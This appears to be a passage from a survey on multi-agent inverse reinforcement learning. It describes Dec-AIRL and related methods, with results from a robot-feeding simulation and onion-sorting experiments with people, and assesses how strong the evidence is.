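Justin Fu, AIRL's first author, returned to the identification problem in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021). He and his co-authors reduce a problem with N agents to N single-agent problems and study when the rewards can be identified exactly. They report learning rewards that generalise to new settings in one-shot games, Markov games and auctions.

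A reward may also include concern for the particular people the expert was with. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) separates an agent's own reward from its altruism, so that a designer can produce behaviour with a different level of altruism.

### People and robots

A robot working beside a person often can't see everything the person sees. *Dec-AIRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) therefore replaces the Markov game with a *decentralised Markov decision process*. Each agent observes only its own local state, such as its joint angles and the object in its hand. The two local states together make up the full state, and both agents share one reward. During training, the discriminator and a value network receive the full state, but each agent's policy uses only its local state. The robot then runs the policy learned for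 the teammate it replaces.

Sengadu Suresh and colleagues let the shared reward depend on actions as well as states because they consider the assumptions behind disentangled rewards too strong. With such a reward, AIRL's recovery theorem does not apply, even if the partner never changes.

In the first test, a simulated robot arm fed a patient, and both the arm and the patient's head could move. The results are averages over 100 episodes. An adverse interaction is unwanted contact, such as the spoon touching the patient near the eye. Co-GAIL is another imitation method for human–robot teams.

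| Method | Steps to finish | Adverse interactions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

The researchers added a small error to the robot's information about the patient to imitate real sensors. MA-AIRL and Co-GAIL had trained on exact information about the full state, so this setup favoured a policy that doesn't rely on such precision. The comparison therefore mainly measures robustness to sensor error rather than the quality of the learned reward.

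In the second test, four pairs of people sorted onions on a conveyor, and the program learned from 40 recordings. The main risk was that both workers would reach for the table at the same time. Across 2,304 states, Dec-AIRL's policy led to 27 such conflicts, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL. In one MA-AIRL failure, the robot misclassified the person's onion as blemished and predicted that the person would throw it away, so both put their onions back at the same time.

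A physical robot then sorted onions with a person in five sessions of ten onions each. The pair found 75% of the blemished onions with Dec-AIRL and 60% with MA-AIRL, while two people found 100%. The difference between the methods is about one onion per session, which is weak evidence that Dec-AIRL works better. The people also followed a fixed routine, so the test doesn't show how well the robot would work with a partner who behaves differently.

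For such partners, Sengadu Suresh and colleagues suggest continuing reinforcement learning from the learned policy. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration using Type-Based IRL*, Sengadu Suresh, Doshi and Banerjee (2025) instead learn a reward that depends on the teammate's type. An agent's type can change during the task, and each agent keeps updating its estimate of the other's type. In another sorting task, taking types into account increased the team's throughput.

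Transfer also has a clear meaning for a shared reward if the new teammate's behaviour is fixed, because the robot should learn the best response to that person. Its meaning is less clear if the designer trains the robot with a simulated partner who is also learning. In the corridor, both could learn to keep left and earn the full shared reward, but the robot would then block a person who keeps right. Demonstrations of how people coordinate would therefore still be useful even if the designer knew the shared reward exactly.
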